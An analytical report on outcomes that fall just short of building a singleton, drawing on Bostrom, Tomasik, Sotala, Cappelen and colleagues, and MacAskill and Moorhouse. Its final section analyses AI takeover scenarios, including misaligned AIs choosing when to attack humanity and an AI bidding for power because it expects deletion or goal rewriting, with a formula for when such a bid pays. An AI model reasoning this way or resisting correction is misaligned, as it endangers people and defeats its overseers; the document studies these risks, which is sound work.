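# Near-miss outcomes of attempts to build a singleton, and how bad they are

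## What a singleton is and what counts as nearly building one

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. According to Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005), this agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach. An attempt to build a good singleton may fail early and leave the world much as it was, but some outcomes just short of success could be worse than never having tried.

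Bostrom doesn't specify what kind of agency a singleton must be. A democratic world republic would count, as would a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine (one far more capable than people at intellectual work) that no one else could threaten or thwart. His oddest example is a moral code that tells its followers to favour other followers. Once enough people live by it, and can spot and punish those who don't, the rest join out of self-interest. If the code is detailed enough to steer the whole world towards common goals, that world is a singleton even without a central government. According to the entry on the term at the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, humanity must at least behave roughly like a coherent agent.

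A singleton does not have to be uniform or heavy-handed. Bostrom compares it to a liberal democratic state, which contains many people pursuing unrelated ends, and he imagines a machine singleton that enforces a few background rules and otherwise goes unnoticed. No singleton has ever existed. He names the League of Nations and the United Nations as the most ambitious attempts so far at even a limited world government. But he thinks it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton, partly because human societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms to nation states and beyond.

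### What a singleton could solve, and what it puts at risk

According to Bostrom, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, in which everyone would gain if all parties held back, but any party that held back alone would be at a disadvantage. A multipolar world, with several independent powers at the top, may be unable to solve some of these. He lists arms races, which are costly even when no war follows, a race to colonise space that burns up the resources the colonists are racing for, and the danger that one state or small group gains an overwhelming technological lead and uses it against everyone else. His last example is a slower process, in which competition could push human evolution towards a form of life that nobody would have chosen. A singleton could change which traits competition rewards.

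The concern about a singleton, however, is that "all the eggs are in one basket". If a state goes bad, competitors may overtake it, its people may emigrate, foreign technology may seep in, and the example of better-run countries may inspire reform or revolution. A bad singleton has no neighbours, so none of these remedies is available. Bostrom adds that a good singleton might preserve a variety of societies within itself as insurance.

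He mentions only briefly that creating a singleton by force could be costly and risky where opponents still have significant power, and that in some situations trying to prevent one could be too. Near misses are among those costs and risks.

### How large a lead a bidder needs

A singleton could form by consent, but a state, company or AI that intends to become one by its own efforts needs a large lead over everybody else. The usual name for this lead, a decisive strategic advantage, comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* quotes a definition of it as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". People who favour racing for such a lead tend to use other words. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has written of "robust military superiority", for example.

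How large an advantage must be to be decisive depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that could have dominated the world in the year 1000 might not do so now. The entry adds that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it, because the winner may also have to be safe from later attacks.

Kaj Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* defines a major strategic advantage, a lower threshold than a decisive one, as a lead sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. A catastrophe here means serious damage to human well-being on a global scale and at least ten million deaths. An AI that attacked civilisation and perished along with it would have held a major advantage but not a decisive one. An actor with only a major advantage can devastate the world but can't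 take control of it. It may still have reasons to act, since Sotala argues that waiting could make its odds even worse.

These definitions are hard to apply to a real case. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* proposes a narrower test, under which an actor has the advantage if it can, alone, stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while it continues to develop its own, and if it would plausibly be willing to do so. The second condition departs from Bostrom, who separates having an advantage from being willing to use it. It also makes the answer depend on the actor. A pathogen that killed 99% of humanity and spared a chosen few might suit a terrorist group, but a democratic government would never release it. A lead is also not decisive if a rival can absorb the first blow and still retaliate with nuclear weapons.

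It is disputed whether advanced AI could provide a lead this large. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe the worry that AI could locate and destroy an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that lets nothing through. They also report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such schemes even if a superintelligence devised them, and that others expect espionage to erode any lead. No one can settle the matter by experiment. Rendall and his co-authors add that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, so two sides may judge the balance of power differently and both expect to win. This matters for near misses because a bidder could sincerely believe that it holds a decisive advantage when it holds only a major one.

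### Four ways of falling just short

In this report, a near miss is an attempt that falls just short of building a good and lasting singleton, and the harm can be enormous. Brian Tomasik uses the term in a similar sense on his website Reducing Suffering, for AI systems whose values come out almost right. The term means almost the opposite in accident prevention, where it refers to an incident that harmed nobody but easily could have. A tyrant who wants to rule the world cruelly and succeeds has built a bad singleton, but this is not a near miss because the tyrant wasn't trying to build a good one. An attempt that ends early and leaves several independent powers in place, about as before, is a plain failure.

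There is no standard vocabulary for the ways of nearly succeeding, and the four labels that follow are this text's own.

In a *contested bid*, the bidder is strong enough to do vast damage but not to win. A state might strike its rival's nuclear forces but miss a few submarines, and lose its own cities to their missiles within the hour.

*Partial control* means the bidder dominates much of the world while rivals survive. For example, an alliance with the best AI systems might run most of the world's economy but still face a nuclear-armed rival it does not dare attack.

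A *short-lived singleton* gains supremacy and later loses it through breakdown, division or decay. One example would be a world government that disarms every national army, rules for thirty years, and then splits into factions that fight over the weapons it had collected.

A *flawed singleton* has complete and lasting supremacy, but its aims are slightly wrong. For example, a machine whose makers told it to keep people content might do so by drugging them forever.

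An attempt could start as one kind of near miss and become another. A contested bid may end in partial control, with the bidder holding whatever it had captured when the fighting stopped. A singleton with slightly wrong aims counts as a short-lived singleton instead if somebody manages to overthrow it. People living under it often couldn't tell which kind it was, because that depends on whether it lasts.

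### Measuring how bad an outcome is

The simplest measure of how bad an outcome is is the number of deaths, and Sotala's threshold of ten million gives a rough idea of the scale. Counting deaths makes a contested bid look terrible, but it may make a flawed singleton that took power without a fight look harmless.

Suffering should be measured separately from deaths, because two outcomes with the same death toll can involve very different amounts of it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) points out that survival does not guarantee a good future, and that even futures in which humans die out could differ greatly in how much suffering they contain.

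How bad an outcome is also depends on whether it can be reversed. Bales (2025), writing on catastrophic risk from AI, takes two examples of existential catastrophe besides extinction from the philosopher Toby Ord: a collapse from which civilisation cannot recover, and a permanent, dystopian dictatorship. Temporary versions of both have already happened in history. Reversibility matters more for a singleton because, as Bostrom notes, surveillance and other security technologies might make it permanently stable. The usual term is lock-in, a state in which values or institutions have become so stable that later correction is very unlikely.

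The fourth yardstick is the share of the future's possible value that is lost. In *Better Futures*, William MacAskill (2025) rates a future against the best feasible one, which he and Fin Moorhouse define as a future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A future worth at least half of that is "mostly great". To find the expected value of the future, he multiplies the chance of avoiding a near-total loss by the value of the future if humanity does avoid it. If the chance is 80% and the value is 10%, figures that he says are close to his own views, the expected value is 8% of the best feasible value. Removing all risk of the near-total loss would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Raising the value of the surviving future to 100% would instead raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large.

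If those numbers are even roughly right, a flawed singleton in which nobody is killed could be a greater loss than a war that kills hundreds of millions but from which civilisation recovers. Many people will balk at this conclusion, and not necessarily because they are confused, since it depends on how much better the best futures are than merely comfortable ones and on giving distant generations great weight. MacAskill himself accepts that special obligations to people alive now generally favour work on survival. His series concentrates on making good futures better and mostly sets aside futures that are worse than nothing. A scale for near misses has to include those futures and run below zero, because a world with more misery than happiness has lost more than all of its possible value.

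### Compared with what?

By any of these measures, the harm of a near miss depends on what would have happened otherwise. If a world of several powers would have managed to stay reasonably peaceful, a near miss loses a great deal of value. But even a flawed singleton might be an improvement if that world was heading towards a ruinous war or an AI that nobody could control.

Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that some level of technology would almost certainly devastate civilisation unless the world governed itself far more tightly than it does now. A comment under the essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* quotes him as saying that the reason to create such governance is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. The essay itself argues that empowering a global government would probably raise existential risk overall. Nobody has a reliable estimate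 of how likely the hypothesis is, so people who agree about what a near miss would look like can still disagree about whether it is worse than plain failure.

Multipolar worlds also vary, so "not trying" could mean any of several situations. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall and colleagues warn that a race between the United States and China could end in one side being overtaken, in war, or in humans losing control to the machines, but they do not think China yet appears bent on racing to superintelligence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that must each choose whether to race or pause, and the result depends on how dangerous superintelligence is and how far ahead the leader is. Under some conditions both find it rational to pause, while under others a race is the only stable outcome, especially when the two are nearly level. Under still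 others, both would prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each holds back from pausing for fear that the other will cheat.

Suppose success is worth 100, plain failure or not trying is worth 40, and a near miss is worth −50. These figures are illustrative and aren't based on data. The expected value of an attempt is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome.

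| Chance of success | Chance of plain failure | Chance of near miss | Value of the attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 40 + 12 − 15 = 37 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 40 + 16 − 10 = 46 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 50 + 4 − 20 = 34 |

Not trying is worth 40. The attempt in the top row is worth less than that and the attempt in the second row is worth more, although both succeed equally often. Relative to not trying, success gains 60 and a near miss loses 90, so an attempt is better than not trying only if success is more than one and a half times as likely as a near miss. The bidder in the bottom row has become more capable. It succeeds more often than the other two, but most of its plain failures have become near misses, so its attempt is worth the least.

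Whether an attempt is worth making can depend on the value assigned to the multipolar world. If that world is worth only 10, the attempt in the top row comes to 28, which is much better. If it is worth 60, the attempt in the middle row comes to 54 and is no longer worth making.

The arithmetic is simplified. It uses one figure, −50, for four very different kinds of near miss, and it assumes that a failed attempt leaves the world at 40, which may not hold if the attempt has frightened rivals into bids of their own. It also treats a gamble as worth its average. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, suggest that the United States and China would each prefer a guaranteed 20% of power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything. Anyone with that attitude to risk may still prefer a certain 40 to an attempt worth 46 on average.

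## How bad a singleton with slightly wrong aims would be

A flawed singleton's mistakes last as long as it does. Some could fill the future with suffering, while others would leave everybody comfortable but still waste most of what the future could have held. The literature is mainly about AI, because a machine might pursue a badly stated goal literally, but several of the arguments would apply just as well to a human government that nobody could remove.

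### Why almost right could be worse than completely wrong

In his near-miss essay on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik starts from the idea that human values are a tiny part of the range of values a mind could have. The standard toy example of an AI with alien values is a "paperclip maximizer", whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It might destroy humanity for raw materials, but it would not value people or animals for their own sake. An AI that cares about roughly what humans care about would create minds, perhaps in vast numbers, and would harm them if it got something wrong.

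In the case he calls SignFlip, an AI holds a perfect representation of human values as a function V, which gives every possible world a score. Its makers tell it to maximise V, but a cosmic ray flips the sign in its memory and it maximises −V. The AI now looks for the lowest-scoring world within its reach, which is by definition the worst, and spreads torment through every galaxy it can colonise. The more accurately its makers described their values, the worse the result. If campaigners had earlier persuaded humanity to care about insects, V would cover insects, and the AI would torment them as well.

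Tomasik hopes this case is unrealistic. Error-correcting memory would deal with cosmic rays, and separate teams could each write out the goal so that a human slip would show up as a mismatch. But people do make this kind of slip. In 2016 an aide to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign wrote that a phishing email was "legitimate", and said afterwards that he had meant to type "illegitimate". The hackers got into the account of John Podesta, the campaign's chairman. A reply of gibberish would have done no harm. At least one AI training run has also had a sign error.

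MisconfiguredMinds is a milder case, and Tomasik thinks it is perhaps slightly more realistic. The makers ask the AI for as many happy creatures as possible, but its idea of a happy mind is a little off, and the brains it builds suffer from depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. Each mind would suffer far less than in SignFlip, because the AI isn't trying to cause suffering. But nobody could catch the error by checking for a misplaced minus sign.

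Extending moral concern to animals can make this case worse too. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so on a crude estimate an AI could simulate 28 cows with the computing power needed for one person. Anyone who values a cow at more than a twenty-eighth of a human would find more suffering in a universe of disordered cows than in one of disordered people.

Something similar already happens without AI. Some Buddhists buy captive animals to set them free, so hunters trap animals to sell for release, keep them in terrible conditions and often trap them again afterwards. If nobody cared about animals, this trade would not exist. Tomasik presumes that concern for animals prevents more suffering than it causes today, but he doubts that this must also be true for a powerful AI.

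He compares the resulting risk to the Laffer curve, on which a government collects nothing at a tax rate of 0% or 100% and the most at some rate in between. With no alignment research (work on giving AI the goals its makers intend), AI would have alien goals and the risk of a near miss would be close to zero. With perfect research, the risk would be zero. In between, it rises to a peak and then falls, so better alignment could raise or lower the risk, depending on which side of the peak humanity is on.

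Nobody knows which side of the curve's peak humanity is on. Tomasik drew the curve without numbers, and it shows only the risk of a near miss. The chance of full success presumably keeps rising with more alignment research, so even someone sure that humanity is still on the upward slope might want more of it. Tomasik thinks people worried about near misses would do better to work on avoiding them directly, for instance by designing goals that are hard to turn into their opposites.

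### When opposing suffering could backfire

Tomasik also offers a calculation, which is the most striking part of his case. Let the largest amount of suffering that the future could contain be 1, and let the share it would contain by default be *s*. He suggests one millionth for *s*, as an example. Now suppose that an effort to make AI care about suffering has two possible results. It usually removes all of it, but with probability *p* the goal flips and the AI produces the maximum. Expected suffering is then

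(1 − *p*) × 0 + *p* × 1 = *p*

where it would otherwise have been *s*. The expected change is *p* − *s*, so the effort does more harm than good whenever *p* is greater than *s*. With *s* at one in a million, even a 1 in 100,000 chance of a flip would multiply expected suffering by ten.

The result is lopsided because there is far less suffering than there could be. Someone who wants to minimize suffering therefore has little to gain if a singleton shares that goal, and an enormous amount to lose if the goal flips and it maximizes suffering instead. A flip would take almost nothing from someone who wants more of a rare thing, such as paperclips, because there are hardly any to lose.

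The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If the disaster is more like MisconfiguredMinds and contains only a thousandth of the maximum suffering, the effort backfires only when *p* is above 1 in 1,000. A default future a thousand times worse than Tomasik's example would give the same threshold. But if success removes only half of the suffering, the threshold falls to about 1 in 2 million. The figure of one millionth is a guess, and there is no good way to improve on it.

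Only the increase in risk from adding a special concern for suffering should count towards *p*, and this may be much smaller than the total risk that an AI's goal flips. Negative utilitarians, who want only to reduce suffering, and classical utilitarians, who also want to increase happiness, agree about which world is worst. An AI that already valued human happiness and disliked human pain would therefore produce torment if its goal flipped, even without that special concern.

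The calculation also leaves out happiness. If a successful attempt would create as much good as a flipped one would create bad, the attempt would be worth making as long as it was more likely to succeed than to flip. That condition is far easier to meet than one in a million. Whether happiness is counted affects the answer more than any engineering detail. Tomasik calls his calculation simplistic and has no settled view on whether concern for suffering is harmful overall. He suspects that it does good among people who can research such questions, but is less sure about trying to write it into an AI.

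### Whether nearly aligned AIs would cause the most suffering

The comparison with a paperclip maximizer is complicated because we can't safely assume that an AI with alien goals would cause no suffering after its takeover. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, define a suffering risk, or s-risk, as one where an adverse outcome would bring severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly more than has ever existed on Earth. They cite an estimate that a single star could support 10^25 minds. In a civilisation of that size, severe suffering among a small fraction of the inhabitants would reach that scale, even if most of the others were happy.

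An AI that is merely indifferent to suffering, such as a paperclip maximizer, could cause suffering on this scale in two ways. It might build worker programs that feel pain, because pain is an efficient way to control behaviour. It might also run research simulations of people and animals that are detailed enough to be conscious, and delete them afterwards.

Other routes on Sotala and Gloor's list require an AI whose goals are close to human ones. An AI that cares only about humans might mistreat every other kind of mind. Bostrom once estimated that each second of delay in colonising space loses 10^14 potential lives, and a classical utilitarian AI that took this literally might send out robots that suffer rather than spend time designing ones that don't. An AI might also obey an instruction to give every living person their own planet or galaxy, with no rules about what happens there, and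 some owners would use theirs for cruelty.

Even an AI that learned its values faithfully from people could go wrong. In Victorian London, opponents of anaesthesia in childbirth objected that it might cause improper dreams, which they thought worse than the pain. An AI that had learned the values of that time and place might have permanently ranked propriety above relief from pain.

Tomasik says it isn't obvious that near-miss AIs carry the most suffering. The AI in MisconfiguredMinds may understand enough about human values to avoid torture, while a paperclip maximizer would have no reason to avoid simulating torture if doing so were useful to it. A near-miss AI might also misunderstand what consciousness is and create very little of it. In that case there could be less suffering than under an AI that served human wishes perfectly, given what some humans wish for. But SignFlip and more realistic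 scenarios like it could be so terrible that they outweigh everything else, even if they are very unlikely. Tomasik says he doesn't know enough to have a firm opinion.

Sotala and Gloor also present a general argument for optimism from Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term future. A rich civilisation could devote some of its matter to producing as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, or as much pain. The amounts produced this way might far exceed all other pleasure and pain, so even a weak tendency towards kindness would leave more pleasure than pain overall. This assumes that pleasure and pain take about the same amount of energy to produce. The argument also fails if a singleton without compassion prevents anyone from producing the pleasure, so it is least reassuring about a flawed singleton.

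A human ruler with slightly wrong values might be less dangerous in this respect than an AI. Tomasik points out that human brains are much alike and that few people would want to create as much suffering as physically possible. He is not completely reassured, because many people have believed that unbelievers deserve to be tortured for eternity.

### When partial safety postpones failure

Another argument that a half-successful effort can do harm doesn't depend on how close an AI's goals are to human ones. In *AI Safety* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025), Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will let her climb higher first, so refusing would be kinder.

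Their argument about AI has four premises. First, a serious safety failure will happen at some point (they suggest defining "serious" as directly causing at least 10,000 deaths). Second, the more powerful AI is expected to be at the first such failure, the worse the expected outcome. Third, safety measures increase how powerful AI is expected to be at that point. Fourth, nobody should do what they expect to make things worse. It follows that people should not provide the safety measures. The authors don't extend this argument to sterilising surgical instruments or checking aircraft, because clean scalpels don't become more dangerous over time.

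An AI that fails while it is weak would probably leave the world much as it was. Partial safety could turn that plain failure into a near miss if it makes the AI behave well until the AI is strong enough to take over as a singleton and make its remaining faults permanent.

The argument depends mostly on the premise that failure is certain. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI without safety measures fails early and does 1 unit of damage, while one with them does 100 units if it ever fails. The safety measures make the damage a hundred times worse if the second AI is sure to fail, but they reduce the expected damage if its chance of failing is below 1 in 100.

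Cappelen and colleagues call people who expect safety to stay ahead of the danger optimists, and doubt that it can. They argue that every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people or devices. Each step towards near-perfect safety is also harder than the last, just as hitting the inner tenth of a bullseye may be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye at all. Doing damage takes no such precision. AI could help with safety too, but even if its power to protect matched its power to harm on average, the power to harm would sometimes be greater, and the later that happened, the worse it would be. In a reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne again list conflict between AI goals and human goals among the obstacles to alignment.

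Other replies accept that AI will fail. One is to limit the damage, like putting a net under the climber. The authors don't object to ordinary measures of this kind, but they think these may also encourage greater risks, as a net may encourage the climber to go higher. Another reply is that we shouldn't focus on the first failure. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and the police can save only the village. Saving it makes the first attack fifteen times as deadly, but they should obviously still do it. The authors accept this but question whether AI disasters would be as independent of one another as these attacks. They have no decisive answer to the view that a bad enough first accident would persuade humanity to stop for good.

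When the abstract by Cappelen and colleagues appeared on an internet forum, one reader asked whether it assumed its conclusion. Another objected that the climbing-chalk analogy doesn't fit the main safety measure people propose, which is to stop building more powerful systems. This seems right, since a pause doesn't help anyone climb higher. Cappelen and colleagues come close to agreeing, since they mention bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware among the policies their argument might support. Their argument is best read as an objection only to safety work that makes it easier to deploy stronger systems.

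### Losing most of the value without great suffering

A singleton could avoid all of these horrors and still be a disaster. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom sorted existential catastrophes, which permanently destroy most of humanity's potential, into four classes. Humanity could die out. It could survive but never reach technological maturity, which he calls permanent stagnation. It could reach maturity with good prospects and later ruin them. Or it could reach maturity in a way that is irreparably defective from the start, which he calls flawed realisation.

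A singleton with slightly wrong aims is the clearest example of flawed realisation, a category that covers both a universe of torment and a pleasant world that falls far short of what was possible. Sotala and Gloor point out that Bostrom's chart of possible harms has a column for "hellish" outcomes, which are worse than terminal ones, but that he put no concrete example in it. A short-lived singleton might instead end in ruin or stagnation, and a contested bid to build one could bring extinction.

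The idea that a small error in an AI's aims could destroy nearly everything of value is usually associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first AI alignment researchers. He argues that value is fragile, meaning that a good future depends on many separate things and that leaving out a single one can make the rest nearly worthless. In his example, an AI with every human value except boredom, and so no wish for novelty, might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. Sotala and Gloor conclude that if he is right, alignment may require getting a very large number of details correct.

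In *No Easy Eutopia*, part of the *Better Futures* series from the research group Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) make a similar case without assuming that AI will go wrong. They describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people who are happy, free and at peace, with minimal suffering among animals and digital beings. They then consider how this future, which most readers would call wonderful, could still lose most of the achievable value.

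A singleton with slightly wrong aims could lose much of the future's value in many ways. The civilisation might stay in one solar system when it could have filled galaxies. It might treat digital minds as property, or give them the vote and let them outnumber humans, which would be a loss if human values are distinctively important. It might fill the world with blissful beings that have no friendships or knowledge, which would waste nearly everything if those goods matter in themselves. But if only conscious experience matters, a world of striving and achievement might be the wasteful one. No option is safe on every reasonable moral view. A singleton with decent intentions could also become flawed if the first generation able to fix its own opinions in place did so before thinking them through.

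People living under a singleton with slightly wrong aims might never notice that anything was wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill write that for most of the time since farming began, most people have lived in societies with slavery, the subjection of women or other grave wrongs, and often even the victims did not see them as wrong. Many present-day moral views imply that the world is in the middle of a catastrophe now. Some imply that the catastrophe is keeping tens of billions of animals in farms, and others that it is the decline of religious faith.

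In a toy model, the value of the future is the product of several scores between 0 and 1, for things like happiness, freedom and diversity. One very low score can then remove most of the value. MacAskill gives the example of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, which average 0.78 but have a product of 0.02. Without the 0.03, the product would be about 0.71. Many small flaws can also remove most of the value. A future that scored 0.9 on each of five factors would be worth 0.59, but one that scored 0.9 on each of twenty would be worth 0.12.

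If a future's value is the product of five factors with random scores, its expected value is about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile has a value of only 0.034, while one at the 99.9th percentile reaches 0.48. The model illustrates the argument rather than supporting it, because these results depend on the assumption that the factors multiply. If the good things in life add up instead, a future with one terrible score keeps most of its value. The main evidence for multiplying is that some goods do seem to behave this way. For example, severe depression alone may keep a person with health, love and money far from an excellent life.

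Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that if value grows in proportion to resources, as total utilitarians believe, a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of the possible value, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Settling all of them would still not achieve most of that value unless most of the galaxies were also devoted to something very specific, because the best uses of resources are probably far better than typical ones.

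The natural way to avoid this conclusion is to cap how good a future can be, so that a comfortable civilisation around one star already gets most of the way to the cap. But if good and bad things count separately, with similar caps, and one star system of good gets more than halfway to its cap, then one star system of bad does equally great harm. One bad part in 10^22 would then be enough to prevent a mostly great future. Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the cap can give a lenient view, but it also implies that one more happy solar system could turn a universe evenly split between joy and misery into a near-perfect one, which is hard to believe.

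A contributor to a 2026 *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns that these fractions make such futures sound bleaker than they are. A future worth one hundred-thousandth of the best is not barren. Our own world, even with all its pain removed, might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible, yet few people would call that world worthless.

### Whether trade and compromise would recover the loss

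Moorhouse and MacAskill claim that the target is small, not that humanity will miss it. People might come to agree on the right values and aim for them. Even if only some people have the right values, they might get most of what they want through moral trade, in which groups with different moral beliefs each give up what matters less to them in return for what matters more.

In one of the essay's examples, a person who sets an upper limit on value rates the common-sense utopia at 0.8 of the best feasible future, and that utopia needs only one solar system. A total utilitarian cares about the other 20 billion galaxies. If the first person takes the solar system and the utilitarian takes everything else, both get nearly all they could hope for. The bargain works because the first person's values have diminishing returns, so each further galaxy adds very little.

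The bargain is much harder when several groups want different things and each sees value as proportional to the resources spent on what it wants. If four such groups split the universe equally and none cares for what the others build, each gets a quarter of its maximum value, too little to count as a mostly great future. They could do better only by finding things that several of them value. A compromise that leaves everyone free within their own territory also raises Sotala and Gloor's worry about private galaxies. Such a deal is barely better than none for someone who thinks that one cruel star system in 10^22 spoils the whole.

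Diminishing returns might apply even to classical utilitarians. In a footnote, MacAskill raises the possibility that they would try to maximise the chance of creating infinite value, or to bargain with distant civilisations or with beings simulating our world. In each case they would pursue the most promising options first, so extra resources would be worth less and less. He replies that the future would still have to be aimed at something very unusual, and that the returns might not diminish if it is possible to create infinite value repeatedly.

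All of these bargains require at least two parties with something to offer. A singleton that resembles a liberal state could let its citizens trade and could enforce their agreements, perhaps better than rival powers could. An AI that controls everything and pursues a single goal has nobody to bargain with inside its domain. Moral trade is therefore a good reason not to build a singleton around one theory of value, but it can't help once such a singleton exists with the wrong theory.

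### Which value systems rank a flawed singleton below plain failure

Almost everyone would choose plain failure over SignFlip. The exceptions would be people who hold what Tomasik, half-jokingly, calls positive utilitarianism. On this view only happiness counts, so a universe of torment is no worse than an empty one. MisconfiguredMinds is also worse than plain failure on most views, unless the world of several powers would produce comparable misery.

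People disagree much more about a comfortable but flawed singleton. One example is the common-sense utopia, assumed here to be permanent and to rule out anything better. Moorhouse and MacAskill assign it illustrative values on three kinds of utilitarian view, with extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1. Plain failure leaves the future open, so it is preferable if its expected value is higher than the utopia's.

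| Limit on value | Value of comfortable flawed singleton | Value of worst feasible future | When plain failure is preferable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0001 | −1 | If the best futures are likelier than the worst by more than about 1 in 10,000 |
| On both good and bad | 0.8 | −1 | Only if a nearly ideal future is very likely |
| On good alone | 0.8 | −10,000 | Never, if there is even a 1 in 50,000 chance of the worst future |

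People who set no limit on value should therefore usually prefer plain failure to a flawed singleton, because almost any realistic chance of a near-best future is worth more than a guaranteed pleasant one. They might choose the singleton if rivalry between the powers was nearly certain to end in extinction. People who set a limit would usually accept the flawed singleton. Those who give extreme weight to the worst outcomes would be the most willing to accept it, provided it really was comfortable, because a world of rivals carries its own risks of suffering. Sotala and Gloor's examples of these risks include competition that rewards anxious, overworked minds, and actors who create suffering to extort concessions from others.

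Outside utilitarianism, judgments of the outcome depend more on how the singleton treats people. If it keeps everybody content by drugging them, someone who thinks that only pleasant experience matters may object only that the experience could be more pleasant or the people more numerous. Someone who values autonomy or knowledge would say that nearly everything worthwhile had been lost, and defenders of rights would add that nobody consented. Many people also think it more important to help those who already exist than to create happy new people. They would not regret that other galaxies stayed empty, so they might prefer a singleton that kept the peace and left the living free to a world still at risk of war.

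Someone unsure which view is right has to put the views on a common scale, and there is no agreed way to do that. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two options. The cautious one has a 90% chance of the common-sense utopia, 5% of a near-best future and 5% of extinction. The bold one has a 70% chance of a near-best future, 20% of extinction and 10% of dystopia. If all three views are scaled to have the same gap in value between extinction and the best future, the bold option is far worse than extinction. If they are scaled so that the spread of possible outcomes matters equally in each, the cautious option is slightly better than the bold one. A third method, which matches the views in pairs on the points where they already agree, makes the bold option much better than the cautious one.

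## How bad a contested bid or partial control would be

A flawed singleton does its damage after it wins. In a contested bid, most of the damage comes from the fighting, and under partial control it comes from a rivalry that the bid failed to end. Bidders could avoid both outcomes by waiting until they were sure to win, but for several reasons they might not wait.

### Why a bidder may act before it can win

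Sotala points out that when an AI that wants to take over has competitors, it is much less clear that it should behave well until it holds a decisive strategic advantage. He considers two AIs, either of which could take over the world if it prepared for long enough. The longer one prepares, the more likely the other is to strike first. Each should therefore act when its overall chance of success is highest, even if that chance is slim.

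Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of winning today and would have a 60% chance after two more years of preparation, but it thinks a rival has a 75% chance of taking over in the meantime. Waiting gives it a 15% chance of winning (a quarter of 60%), so it does better by acting now, although it will probably lose. A state that expects another state to overtake it is in a similar position.

In a scenario that Sotala calls "the wars of the desperate AIs", many organisations build AIs that don't share human values and aren't yet very capable. Each AI reasons that some other prototype is probably stronger and that its own prospects can only get worse. Several of them turn on humanity and do catastrophic damage before people contain them. They don't need to be superintelligent to do this. *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* argues that the abilities Sotala worries about most (biological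 warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation) could appear at any point between today's narrower systems and superintelligence. For example, an AI might be excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at everything else a conquest requires.

Some bids will also come from bidders that have misjudged their chances. Suppose a hundred AIs each have a 15% chance of winning, and each will act only if it believes its chance is at least 40%. If their estimates scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, nearly all of them won't act. But the most optimistic one will, on average, overestimate its chance by about 25 points, just enough to make it act. The more potential bidders there are, the more likely the first to move is badly mistaken. A feeble attempt will simply fail and provide a useful warning, but an attempt by an AI that has a pathogen could cause a catastrophe.

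### The chance of success a bidder needs

Whether a bid looks worthwhile depends on how the bidder values three outcomes. Let *W* be the value to the bidder of winning, *S* the value of not trying, and *L* the value of trying and losing. If its chance of success is *p*, an attempt is worth *pW* + (1 − *p*)*L* to it on average. This is greater than *S* when

*p* > (*S* − *L*) / (*W* − *L*)

With *W* fixed at 100, four examples show how the threshold moves.

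| Value of not trying (*S*) | Value of losing (*L*) | Chance of success above which the bidder tries |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 40 | 20 | 0.25 |
| 60 | 20 | 0.5 |

A bidder that has a tolerable life and would lose everything if it failed needs a 40% chance of success before it will try. If its life without trying gets much worse, as in the second row, a 10% chance is enough. Sotala's desperate AIs are in this position, as is an AI that expects its makers to delete it or rewrite its goals next month.

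In the third row, losers can expect decent treatment and nothing else changes. The threshold falls from 0.4 to 0.25, so more bids become worthwhile. Making life better for those who don't try has the opposite effect. In the fourth row, losers are treated just as mildly, but the bidder has more to give up, so it needs a 50% chance of success. To offset raising *L* from 0 to 20, *S* would have to rise from 40 to 52. Mercy can still be worthwhile once a bid is under way, because a bidder that expects none has no reason to stop fighting.

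Whether a bidder would take the gamble also depends on how much it values winning. If it values every extra galaxy as much as the last, *W* might be 10,000 when *S* is 40 and *L* is 0, so it would accept a 0.4% chance of winning. A bidder whose values have diminishing returns may already have most of what it wants, so *S* is close to *W* and it would refuse even good odds.

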